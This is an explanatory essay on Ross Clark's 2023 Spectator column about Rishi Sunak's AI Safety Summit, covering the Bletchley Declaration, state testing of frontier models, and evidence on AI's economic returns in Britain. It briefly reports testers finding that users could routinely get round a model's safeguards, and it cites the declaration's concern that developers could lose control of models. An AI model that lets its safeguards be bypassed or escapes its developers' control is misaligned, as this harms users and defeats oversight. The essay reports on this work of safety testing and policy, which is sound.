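# Ross Clark on Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 2023

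## What was the AI Safety Summit, and what did Ross Clark write about it?

Ross Clark, a British journalist born in 1966, writes a column and unsigned editorials for The Spectator, a conservative weekly magazine in London. His column of 8 June 2023, *Is AI all it's cracked up to be?*, discussed the British government's newly announced plan for Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, to host an international summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Clark argued that Sunak had turned to AI because he could not get the trade deal with the United States that he would rather have brought home from Washington. He also doubted whether AI would make Britain much richer. The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country estate where codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

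Clark is an economic commentator with free-market views. He has written for The Spectator for three decades and writes regularly for The Times, the Telegraph and the Daily Mail, according to his publisher's author page, Swift Press' *Ross Clark*. His books include *Not Zero*, an attack on British climate policy, and *Britain is Bust*, on the country's public finances. He often writes about ministers' enthusiasm for expensive projects, and the June column is closer to that work than to any debate about technology.

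### From Washington to Bletchley Park

The government announced the summit on Wednesday 7 June, as Sunak visited Washington to see President Joe Biden. Clark wrote that the news came out "this morning" in his column *Is AI all it's cracked up to be?*, which The Spectator Australia posted under the same title on 8 June. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave safety as the reason for the summit. Countries, technology companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks. The release cited a warning from dozens of experts a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do.

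Much of the rest reads like a case for investing in British AI. Britain ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China. Its AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, had just opened London offices, and the data company Palantir was about to make Britain its European headquarters for AI. Clark was inclined to see the summit as economic policy, and these details give that view plenty of support.

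About 150 people attended the summit in November, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists among the leading participants Kamala Harris, the US vice-president; Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Elon Musk. China also attended, and Sunak (2023) took some satisfaction in this in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, because some people had told him not to invite the Chinese and others had said they would never agree to anything. Trade unionists and campaigners were unhappy with the guest list. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* describes an open letter, signed by more than 100 people, that called for workers, communities and civil society to have a place.

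On the first day, the governments published a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported for Reuters that the United States and China both signed it. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued by the UK government, begins with the benefits the signatories expect from AI and the risks people already face from it in areas such as housing, employment and justice. It then turns to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, together with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The signatories warn that people might deliberately misuse such models, or that developers might lose control of them because the models behave in ways their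 makers did not intend. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they accept that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible, though they do not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The declaration contains very little that one government could hold another to. The governments "resolve" to cooperate and "affirm" that research is urgent. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop matching policies at home, though approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". They agree that developers of frontier AI carry a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and they "encourage" these developers to be open about how they will measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration has no penalties, inspectors or budget, creates no regulator, and doesn't forbid anyone to build anything. It sets no firm deadline, though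 the governments hope to meet again in 2024.

On the second day, what Sunak called "like-minded governments" made a separate agreement with AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. Until then, Sunak said, only the companies that made the models had checked them for safety. But the detailed terms committed countries only to develop state-led testing "depending on their circumstances", according to the UK government's summary, and companies only to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The terms do not require a company to hold back a model that performs badly, or define what counts as performing badly. Isabel Hardman pointed out in her Spectator piece *What has Sunak’s AI summit achieved?* that nobody could enforce the arrangement.

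Several participants wanted to go further. Some expected that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Participants also suggested that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, and that state testers should start work early in a model's training. The British chair wrote these ideas down and left them for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

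Britain had begun hiring people for state-led testing before the summit. Earlier in 2023 the government had appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a new research team. It gave the team an initial £100 million and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute at the summit, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Sunak had explained the thinking a week before the summit in a speech published as the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that ministers could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, so the state should first learn to evaluate the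 models.

The AI Safety Institute began as a research and testing body without a regulator's powers, and its access to unreleased models depended on the companies' goodwill. The United States set up its own institute in the same week, and the two agreed to work together. Governments at Bletchley also backed an international report on the state of AI science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Britain and its partners, including Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

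### The June 2023 column

Clark wrote before any of this had happened. He was working from the announcement, the prime minister's trip and some figures about AI in business, and he covered the diplomacy in one paragraph.

Clark starts with trade. He says Sunak would ideally have been in Washington to announce a deal between Britain and the United States, but Biden had made it clear that trade deals with anyone were not a priority. As evidence, Clark cites the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises green industries, which he calls "a huge protectionist device dressed up as a fiscal and environmental measure".

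Clark made the same complaint about Biden and the same law in November 2023, in an article on The Spectator's *Ross Clark* page about a trade agreement between Britain and the state of Florida. In December he went further in a Spectator piece headlined "A Trump presidency could be good for Britain". He thought Britain would very likely have had its deal by then if Donald Trump had stayed in office. He plainly cared about the missing agreement, and it influenced his view of the announcement that came in its place.

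Clark infers a motive from the missing deal, writing that Sunak "seems to have decided that securing something on AI is the next best thing". The "seems" is warranted, because Clark quotes no official and cites no document. His evidence is the timing: Sunak was in Washington with no trade deal to announce, and the AI summit was announced during the same visit. That fits Clark's reading, but it would fit equally well if Sunak had wanted the summit anyway and thought a meeting with the American president was a good moment to announce it.

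Clark also writes that Sunak hoped the summit would be the first step towards Britain hosting a new global AI regulator. The official press release was less definite, referring to an "international framework". But two days after Clark's piece, The Spectator's unsigned leading article *Don't stifle AI* (2023) also reported that Sunak was proposing a research centre and regulatory body in Britain. It compared the international body he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The summit did not produce a global regulator. The British and American institutes are national bodies, and neither was set up to license anything.

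The rest of the column is about money. Clark mentions the government's £3.7 billion figure and notes that the share price of Nvidia, the American company that makes chips for AI systems, had nearly tripled since the previous September. He describes the £3.7 billion a little loosely as what AI is worth to the British economy. The government was describing the contribution of the AI sector, which excludes whatever a bank or a hospital gains or loses by using AI.

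To Clark, AI looks like "the obvious next big thing" in a world that moves from one bubble to another, and he expects investors to make and lose paper fortunes on it. But he points out that the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s did herald the internet age, though it came more slowly than investors had hoped and without some of the companies they had backed. By this reasoning, AI could still change the economy even if share prices collapsed. Neither a crash nor a boom in Nvidia shares would therefore show whether Clark is right about the technology.

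Clark's doubt about the technology itself rests on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. By his account, it found that fewer businesses were using AI in 2022 than in 2019 and that most said it had raised their costs. He acknowledges that McKinsey had seen enthusiasm for earlier technologies fade in the same way before they spread widely.

Clark ends by calling it "perfectly logical" to ask whether the technology deserves its reputation, and whether Sunak's keenness on it amounts to "hype ruling over reality". He does not claim that it does, so quoting the phrase as his conclusion would misrepresent him.

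Clark gives half a sentence to safety, the summit's declared purpose, noting that many people are worrying whether AI will "steal our jobs or even finish off ...". He offers no opinion on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, or on whether governments ought to test AI models or could agree on how. His column is about whether Sunak should expect AI to bring growth, which makes it incomplete as an argument against the summit. Even if Clark was right that AI was saving companies very little money, a model could still help someone write malicious software, and the case for testing it would stand. Clark showed that Sunak might have had mixed reasons for hosting the summit, but not whether it was worth holding.

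### Did Clark write about the summit again?

Clark does not seem to have written about the summit in The Spectator when it met. His signed articles there from the start of October 2023 include nothing on Bletchley Park or AI. The autumn entries on The Spectator's *Ross Clark* page show that, around the days of the summit, he was asking what had stopped a housing crash, whether lockdown had needed to be the law, and whether Sunak's targets for electric cars would backfire. In November and December he wrote about inheritance tax, aviation fuel, the Covid inquiry and the COP28 climate conference. The dated list on The Spectator Australia's *Ross Clark* page, which runs to 8 February 2024, includes nothing on the subject either. The June 2023 column is his only signed piece on the summit found so far, though he may have written about it for one of his newspapers.

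Readers can easily mistake other people's work for Ross Clark's. Those who search for The Spectator's view of the summit often find Hardman's verdict, which she wrote as it closed. On 3 November, The Spectator Australia published an article with the same opening as hers under the blunter headline *Sunak's AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023), which sounds rather like one of Clark's.

The magazine's leading articles are more easily mistaken for Clark's work, because he does write some of them and could in principle have contributed to any. They are unsigned, so nobody outside the magazine can tell. The Spectator's *We have more to fear from social media than AI* (2023) was the editorial in the issue of the summit week. Its writer sided with Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister then working for Meta, in warning against "speculative, sometimes futuristic predictions", but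 devoted most of the page to attacking Meta's power over the news. A sceptical reader of the June column might think the editorial sounds like Clark.

*Don't stifle AI* shows why that guess is unsafe. The editorial assumes that AI clever enough to cure cancer could also do enormous damage, and it warns that panicky regulation will kill a promising British industry, as it says regulation killed genetically modified crops. Two days earlier, under his own name, Clark had wondered whether AI amounted to much at all. One person could hold both views, but the editorial is no evidence that Clark did. There was no house line for him to follow either. Sean Thomas, writing in The Spectator in the week of the summit, thought the summit looked like "a sincere and valuable attempt" at global governance, and a former Downing Street adviser had argued for regulation in the previous issue, in a feature that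 also ran as The Spectator Australia's *Mind games* (2023).

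## Why did Sunak hold the summit, and why did it concentrate on extreme risks?

Clark was right that no trade deal was on offer. A week before the visit, Sunak's spokesman said that Britain was "not seeking to push a free trade agreement" with the United States, BNN Bloomberg reported. Sunak said that a deal had not been a priority for either country "for a while now", according to The Independent's *UK trade deal with US 'has not been priority' Rishi Sunak admits*. The Conservatives had promised one in their 2019 manifesto, but the plan had been on hold since Biden took office, as HuffPost UK noted in April 2023. It is harder to establish that the AI summit took the deal's place.

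### What Sunak brought home from Washington

On 8 June, Sunak and Biden announced an economic partnership called the Atlantic Declaration. Clark does not mention it, so he evidently wrote his column before it was published. The UK Government's *The Atlantic Declaration* covers five areas: new technologies, economic security and supply chains, digital policy, clean energy, and defence together with health security and space.

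The commercial gains were modest. The UK Government's *UK and US launch first-of-its kind economic partnership* lists an agreement in principle to make it easier for about 55,000 British businesses to send data to America, which officials expected to save them £92.4 million a year. The two countries would also start negotiating over minerals for electric car batteries. If those talks succeeded, American buyers of cars containing minerals that British firms had mined or processed could claim a $3,750 tax credit under the Inflation Reduction Act. Sunak was therefore seeking a way around part of the law that Clark had called protectionist. Much of the rest was plans to explore, consult or cooperate, and senior officials were still meeting to discuss progress almost a year later (The White House, 2024).

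A few paragraphs of the declaration deal with AI. The important one for Sunak contained an American promise to attend his summit "at a high level". Without that promise, the summit would have looked rather insubstantial.

The declaration as a whole was the closest thing to a substitute for a trade deal. DW's *UK-US* described it as a "watered-down version" of one, and *Sunak and Biden launch 'Atlantic Declaration' economic-security partnership* (Dunton, 2023) reported Labour's complaint that it fell short of what the government had promised. Clark had seen only the AI announcement, which Downing Street released a day before the rest, and he overstated its importance to the trip.

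The idea of a summit also came before the trip. The week after Sunak met Sam Altman in Downing Street, an article headlined *Rishi to outline his vision for Britain to take the world lead* said that he wanted to host an international summit and would raise it with Biden. On 3 June, the Indian magazine The Week (2023) relayed a Times report that he was considering a global AI watchdog in London.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) dates the idea even earlier. It reports that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and invited them to the summit during the meeting. It also says he asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the UK government's announcement of 7 June dates that warning to the previous week, after the 24 May meeting.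 Perhaps the chief executives had signed a text that was not yet public, or perhaps TIME's informants merged two conversations. The official note of the meeting, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), does not mention a summit, but it records that they discussed "existential threats" and possible international collaboration on safety.

Sunak was talking about extreme risks a fortnight before he flew to Washington, and newspapers knew of the summit plan before he left. The summit was therefore not a hurried substitute for a trade deal that Biden had just refused. Sunak may still have wanted a substitute, because he had known for months that he would have no trade deal to announce and had plenty of time to look for something else. But the deal had been out of reach for more than two years, so its absence cannot explain why he chose AI, or why he chose it that spring.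 The release of ChatGPT six months earlier and the developers' own warnings explain both much better. Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023) thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action.

### Other explanations for the summit

Sunak explained his reasons in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. He said the biggest developers of AI were themselves warning of extreme dangers, so leaders had a responsibility to take the warnings seriously. He quoted the experts' statement about extinction, but told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough, and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security.

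Sunak also said that by leading on safe AI, Britain would attract "even more of the new jobs and investment" that the technology would bring. Clark had suspected an economic motive in June, and by October Sunak was stating one publicly. A speech is weak evidence of what a politician privately thinks, but the record of the May meeting gives this speech some support.

Several writers saw Brexit as a reason for the summit. Hardman's reading was that, for Sunak, putting Britain at the front of the conversation was partly about the country's identity after leaving the European Union. The government had said something similar in June, when it boasted that leaving the EU let Britain act "more quickly and agilely" on AI. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK in His Meeting* reported that American and EU officials had met in Sweden in May to discuss rules for AI without Britain. *Don't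 stifle AI*, the leading article in The Spectator, treated this exclusion as an opportunity for Britain to hold a neutral position between the two and speak up for enterprise as well as caution. The business columnist Andrew Orlowski was more scornful, writing in UnHerd (2023) that a country that had pioneered the computer now wanted to be "a bureaucratic overlord, the chief junketeer".

The Brexit explanation is compatible with Clark's. A trade deal with America was supposed to show what Britain could gain by acting alone, and an AI summit could show the same thing at far lower cost.

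Other explanations concerned Sunak's own prospects. Some people in Downing Street thought he could score political wins by contrasting his fluency on technology with other politicians' hesitancy, according to Heale's (2023) Spectator article, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, Matthew Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill thought this could explain why Sunak was organising an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. But he also thought Sunak should be "taken at his word", since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

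The least charitable explanation was that Sunak wanted a job in the technology industry. The New World's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI* predicted that he would lose the election and end up in a glass office in Silicon Valley, talking about AI. Labour politicians made the same accusation, according to the writer Calum Chace, and Sunak's deferential interview with Elon Musk after the summit did nothing to dispel the suspicion. These critics had no direct evidence and based their claim on the opinion polls, Sunak's fondness for California and Nick Clegg's earlier move to Meta.

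Part of the prediction came true. ACOBA, the committee that advises former ministers on new jobs, records in *Sunak, Rishi* that Sunak's appointments as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic became public in October 2025. Both posts are part-time, and he told the committee that his Microsoft salary would go to his charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic*. The Anthropic post is also paid.

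These jobs do not show what he wanted in 2023. AI companies would value a former prime minister who knew their business whether he had courted them or simply taken an interest, and Sunak has also taken posts at Goldman Sachs and at universities. But the jobs raise a fair question about conflicts of interest, whatever his motive. That question came up again in 2026, when Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, joined Anthropic to run its international affairs, as openDemocracy reported. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers what checks they had made before letting Clifford stay as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

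### The case for concentrating on frontier AI

Some people around Downing Street had worried about extreme risks before Sunak took them up. James W. Phillips, a former science and technology adviser to the prime minister, recalled in The Spectator that his team had often talked to researchers at AI companies. Some of them, he wrote, were frightened by what they were building and believed they were much closer to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) than anyone was saying in public.

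A week after the summit, Clifford gave the fullest explanation of its agenda to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. He called the situation the calm before the storm. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the 2024 models to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More money reliably produced more capable models, but nobody could predict what a particular model would be able to do, and its maker would then offer it to almost anyone.

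Governments could not safely leave the checking to the companies either. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, which Clifford thought responsible, but it had no serious competitor at the time. A company with rivals close behind would lose customers with every month of testing. Private firms also lacked the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help with the worst cyber or biological attacks.

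There was also a diplomatic argument for a summit on extreme risks. The G7, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were already discussing AI, but none had put safety at the centre. A supporter of the summit wrote in PoliticsHome that governments had no shared understanding of frontier risks or of what to do about them. A two-day meeting could make some progress on that, but probably very little if it tried to cover every problem that AI might cause. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg a fortnight before the summit that Sunak was pressing other countries to accept that AI could do "catastrophic harm", and the Bletchley Declaration did include the word "catastrophic".

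### The objections

Many experts thought the government should have put existing harms ahead of extreme risks. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, welcomed China's signature but objected to the emphasis on frontier models. She said in City A.M.'s *'Doom mongering' Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* that powerful AI systems of the past ten years were "already doing real harms". Civil society groups at the summit, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, urged governments to regulate established harms first. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, doubted that anyone could say much about the long term. He warned in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often gives results "no better than random".

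Tarassenko's point is a stronger objection to confident forecasts of superintelligence than to the summit's main practical proposal, which was to test each new model to find out what it could do. If nobody can predict a model's abilities, that is a reason to test it.

The organisers denied that they had ignored present harms. Clifford told MPs that the summit had sessions on how AI might affect society, and government researchers showed participants a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant who appeared with him, said that reports of a split between present-day and existential risks had been "massively oversold". But Clifford acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. The critics were therefore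 right that the summit gave these harms lower priority, although it did not exclude them.

The government had a weaker answer on jobs. It did not invite the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Hardman reported that when Sunak was asked at his closing press conference whether AI would take people's work, he called it a "co-pilot" and gave the example of someone clearing a backlog of benefits tribunals faster. That may well be good for the claimants, but the example leaves open how many staff the tribunals service will need once the backlog has gone.

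Smaller companies feared that the largest ones would use talk of catastrophe to obtain rules that only they could afford. Lewis Liu, who ran the AI firm Eigen Technologies, told City A.M. that the declaration reflected the agenda of "Big Tech companies seeking to dominate the policy-making process". He worried especially about open-source models, which anyone can use and modify. *Don't stifle AI* had already suggested in June that AI chiefs might want regulation because they were afraid of "small upstarts". Phillips, who was far more alarmed about AI, also feared that companies would write their own rules, but he wanted tougher outside oversight.

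The AI minister told City A.M. that he would "absolutely hate" to see the big laboratories capture regulation. Chace called it "risible" to suggest that technology bosses had spread the idea of existential risk to distract attention from present harms. Neither reply offers start-ups much reassurance. It matters more that the summit imposed no rules, and so no new costs on small firms. It was less clear how much influence they would have over later rules. Of the nine developers at the second day's talks on testing, Clifford described only Mistral, a French company that had already raised a lot of money, as an important voice for open-source AI.

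### Where Clark's doubt fits

Clark took no side in this argument, and his doubts about AI's economic value do not settle it. Value and danger are connected only in that AI would be neither profitable nor dangerous if it could do almost nothing. But McKinsey, whose survey Clark relied on, suggested that enthusiasm might have levelled off because companies were discovering how much they had to reorganise to use AI well. A criminal working alone would not face that obstacle.

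Early tests gave some support to the summit's focus on extreme risks. TIME reported that the AI Safety Institute had examined 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before release. It found no significant new risks in Google's Gemini Ultra. British and American testers found that a version of Anthropic's Claude was better than any other model they had tried at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could routinely get round its safeguards. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said that such tests could identify dangers but not rule them out. These results show that governments could learn useful things by testing models, but not that catastrophe was likely. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the reassuring result for Gemini Ultra is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

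Political interest in the subject faded before the reasons for it did. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", Fortune (2025) reported. He had no new test results to justify this change of priorities.

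## Did the evidence support Clark's doubt that AI would make Britain richer?

Clark got the most important figure in his argument wrong. He wrote that 63 per cent of businesses had seen their costs rise after adopting AI. In the survey he was citing, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), 63 per cent of respondents said that AI had raised their revenue. The correction removes much of the case he made in June 2023, but later evidence from Britain gives his doubts more support.

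### What the McKinsey survey found

McKinsey's chart can't show how many businesses saw their costs go up because, according to a note under it, it leaves out everyone who reported a cost increase or no change, or who didn't know. The mistake is easy to understand, though. The chart sets cost decreases beside revenue increases for each business activity, and the averages, 32 per cent and 63 per cent, add up to 95, so at a glance they look like opposite answers to one question.

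Most of Clark's other figures are right, including the 32 per cent with lower costs, and "scarcely half" is a fair description of the 52 per cent who reported savings in supply chain management. But he overstated the sample as 1,800 corporations. McKinsey had 1,492 respondents, each answering for an employer, and only 744 of them worked for an organisation that had adopted AI.

He also accurately reported McKinsey's adoption figures of 20 per cent in 2017, 58 per cent in 2019 and 50 per cent in 2022. However, McKinsey changed its definition of adoption twice in those years. In 2017 a business had to use AI in a core part of its operations or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it needed at least one AI capability in its processes or products, and from 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, such as marketing. Under the last definition, the figures were 50 per cent in 2020, 56 per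 cent in 2021 and 50 per cent in 2022. Adoption had stalled, as McKinsey said, but the fall from 58 per cent may be partly due to the new definition.

Clark explained the waning enthusiasm by saying that "AI simply isn't saving many businesses money." That claim holds with the corrected figures, since only a third of respondents reported savings, but it no longer explains much, because nearly twice as many reported extra revenue. About a quarter of respondents attributed at least 5 per cent of their organisation's 2021 operating profit to AI. And 63 per cent expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next three years, which suggests that most were not losing money on it. McKinsey blamed the plateau in adoption on a shortage of skilled staff and on companies' reluctance to pay for the reorganisation that AI required. Clark's description of the survey as "remarkably downbeat"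 fits its findings on adoption but not those on returns.

Costs alone cannot show whether a business has benefited from AI. Suppose a furniture shop installs an AI system that recommends products to customers. Its costs rise by £1 million a year, including the extra stock it has to buy, and its revenue rises by £3 million. The shop makes £2 million more profit, but a survey of costs alone would count it among the businesses that AI had made worse off.

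Britain would not necessarily be £2 million richer, though, because the shop might have taken its new customers from a nearby rival, whose loss would cancel much of the gain. So the corrected figure does not prove that Sunak was right to expect growth. Most of the reported gains were also small, with 36 of the 63 per cent putting the increase in revenue at 5 per cent or less. These were managers' own estimates, and McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, had a commercial interest in favourable results.

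### A survey from before ChatGPT

McKinsey questioned its respondents in May and August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Businesses were mostly reporting on older technologies. Among those that had adopted AI, 39 per cent used software that automates routine office processes and 34 per cent used computer vision. Only 11 per cent said they used transformers, the type of neural network on which ChatGPT runs.

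Clark could therefore learn something about companies from the survey, but very little about the systems that had prompted Sunak's summit. A firm that struggles to reorganise around one kind of software will probably struggle with the next. But the survey could not show what a chatbot would cost to run or how many people would want one. Clark gave the survey's publication date, December 2022, without mentioning that the answers were older.

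The plateau in AI adoption ended almost at once, as Clark had allowed it might. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* puts adoption at 55 per cent in 2023, 72 per cent in 2024 and 88 per cent in 2025. The share of respondents whose organisations used generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025.

### The £3.7 billion and the bubble

The government's £3.7 billion figure was sounder than Clark's cost figure, but it covered only AI companies, while Clark was asking whether AI would make Britain richer. It comes from the *Artificial intelligence sector study*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) published that March. The study identified 3,170 AI companies in Britain and estimated their gross value added, which is roughly the value of what they produced minus what they paid other firms for goods and services.

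Because the figure covers only companies that sell AI, it would rise if a software company replaced an old product with an AI version that worked no better. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* shows how quickly the sector has grown since:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross value added | £3.7 billion | £5.8 billion | £11.8 billion |
| Revenue | £10.6 billion | £14.2 billion | £23.9 billion |
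| Employees | 50,040 | 64,539 | 86,139 |
| Companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |

Gross value added more than tripled in two years. The number of companies rose by 58 per cent in the second year, so some of the growth may come from existing firms that had moved into AI. Even £11.8 billion is well under one per cent of the British economy. If AI is going to make the country noticeably richer, most of the gain will have to come from businesses that use it.

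Clark's point that the internet outlived the dotcom bubble is the best argument in his column. Fierce competition can hurt investors while helping everyone else, because it forces suppliers to cut prices.

But the comparison also makes Clark's doubt hard to test. He gave no date by which AI should have raised growth, and his account fits a slow start followed by a boom as well as it fits lasting disappointment. Later figures can't refute his scepticism for that reason, though they can make it look more or less reasonable.

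### Is AI making British businesses more productive?

Far more British businesses use AI than when Clark wrote. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with at least 10 employees using it rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses conducted between January and April, found a similar level. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reported that adoption in that survey had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 per cent.

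Other surveys produce much higher numbers, partly because their respondents are different. When researchers asked senior executives whether their firm used any AI technology, those at 71 per cent of British firms said yes. The ONS found that 55 per cent of working people used AI for work or education, so some employees are probably using it without their employer counting it.

Much of this use is limited. Of the firms in the ONS survey that had adopted AI, only 10 per cent said they used it extensively, and 15 per cent said more than half their staff used it in their daily work. The average adopter had 1.6 types of AI technology, up from 1.4 in 2023. In information and communication, 58 per cent of businesses use AI, compared with 13 per cent in construction.

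There is less evidence that AI has raised productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. That period covers most of the time since Clark's column, and the result is roughly what he would have predicted. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Their forecast deserves less weight than their account of the past, but AI systems have improved so quickly that past results are also a poor guide to future effects.

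*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the latest McKinsey survey, conducted in May and June. Of 1,719 respondents worldwide, 89 per cent said their organisations regularly used AI and 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive. Only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

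This gap has several possible causes. People may overestimate how much time they save, or spend the saved time on work that earns nothing. Competition may lead firms to pass the benefit to customers through lower prices, so the country gains but the firms' profits don't rise. Tinkoff and colleagues put most weight on companies' failure to redesign how they work. Nearly three-quarters of the small group of companies with the largest profits from AI had fundamentally changed their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. McKinsey gave much the same explanation in 2022, and Clark quoted it.

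The 2026 survey also gives some support to his complaint about costs. AI again saved money most often in supply chain management, but only 41 per cent of respondents using it there reported savings. Revenue gains were most common in marketing and sales, where 37 per cent reported them. The equivalent figures in 2022 were 52 and 70 per cent, although McKinsey has since changed the question, so the decline may not be real. One respondent in five said running costs had made their organisation limit its use of AI.

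Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) describes research by the British Chambers of Commerce, a business lobby group, in which firms said AI was saving staff time. The Chambers used the findings to ask for more government support.

The national accounts have started to show an effect as well. The economy grew by 0.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the information and communications sector contributed almost half of that, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy’s performance* (2026). Output in computer programming and consultancy, a category that includes AI companies, rose by 3.7 per cent that quarter, after rising 3.8 per cent the quarter before. Businesses also bought a lot more computer hardware.

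Clark opened his column by asking whether AI would be "a new engine of growth for the UK economy", and by the summer of 2026 it seemed to be one. But his dotcom comparison should make people cautious about this kind of growth. Spending on computers adds to investment in the year a company buys them, whether or not they ever pay for themselves, and the late 1990s had an investment boom too. The programming figures are better evidence because customers were paying for that work, but the figures also cover much software besides AI.

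The strongest support for Clark's suspicion of hype comes from the government's own forecasts. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for ministers in January 2025, put the potential gain from AI at £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that this figure came from a report commissioned by Google, which sells AI (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The report predicted the gain only "under the right conditions". The government's own estimate is now £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, which Narayan called "hugely uncertain".

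Ministers had therefore been repeating a technology company's figure that was more than three times their later central estimate of £120 billion. Even the lower estimates would make AI economically important, because they imply that it could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth, which has been very slow in Britain since the financial crisis of 2008. The evidence so far supports Clark's warning that the gains would come later than enthusiasts hoped, but gives much less support to the idea that they might not come at all.

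### Clark's earlier view of AI and jobs

Clark had once expected AI to be extremely disruptive. His undated Spectator piece *Will Artificial Intelligence put my job at risk?* predicted that technology would do to white-collar work what it had done to manual work over the previous 200 years. The piece is probably from 2014, because he announced a Spectator event on Wednesday 18 June and addressed the editor as "Mr Nelson". He thought there might be fewer doctors, and that lawyers, accountants and bankers could expect the same. He joked that somebody would soon sell his editor a machine that wrote articles to order, with a button for the "standard Conservative viewpoint", and ChatGPT could write such articles eight years later.

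Employers have not yet cut many jobs because of AI. About half of the British businesses using it told the ONS that it had made no difference to their headcount, and just under 7 per cent of medium-sized ones reported a reduction. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. Only 14 per cent of the 2026 respondents said it had, though 39 per cent expected cuts in the year ahead. AI is largely changing the sort of jobs Clark had in mind. Firms using AI to create images most often reported effects on creative and design roles, and those using it to process data most often named clerical work and data analysis.

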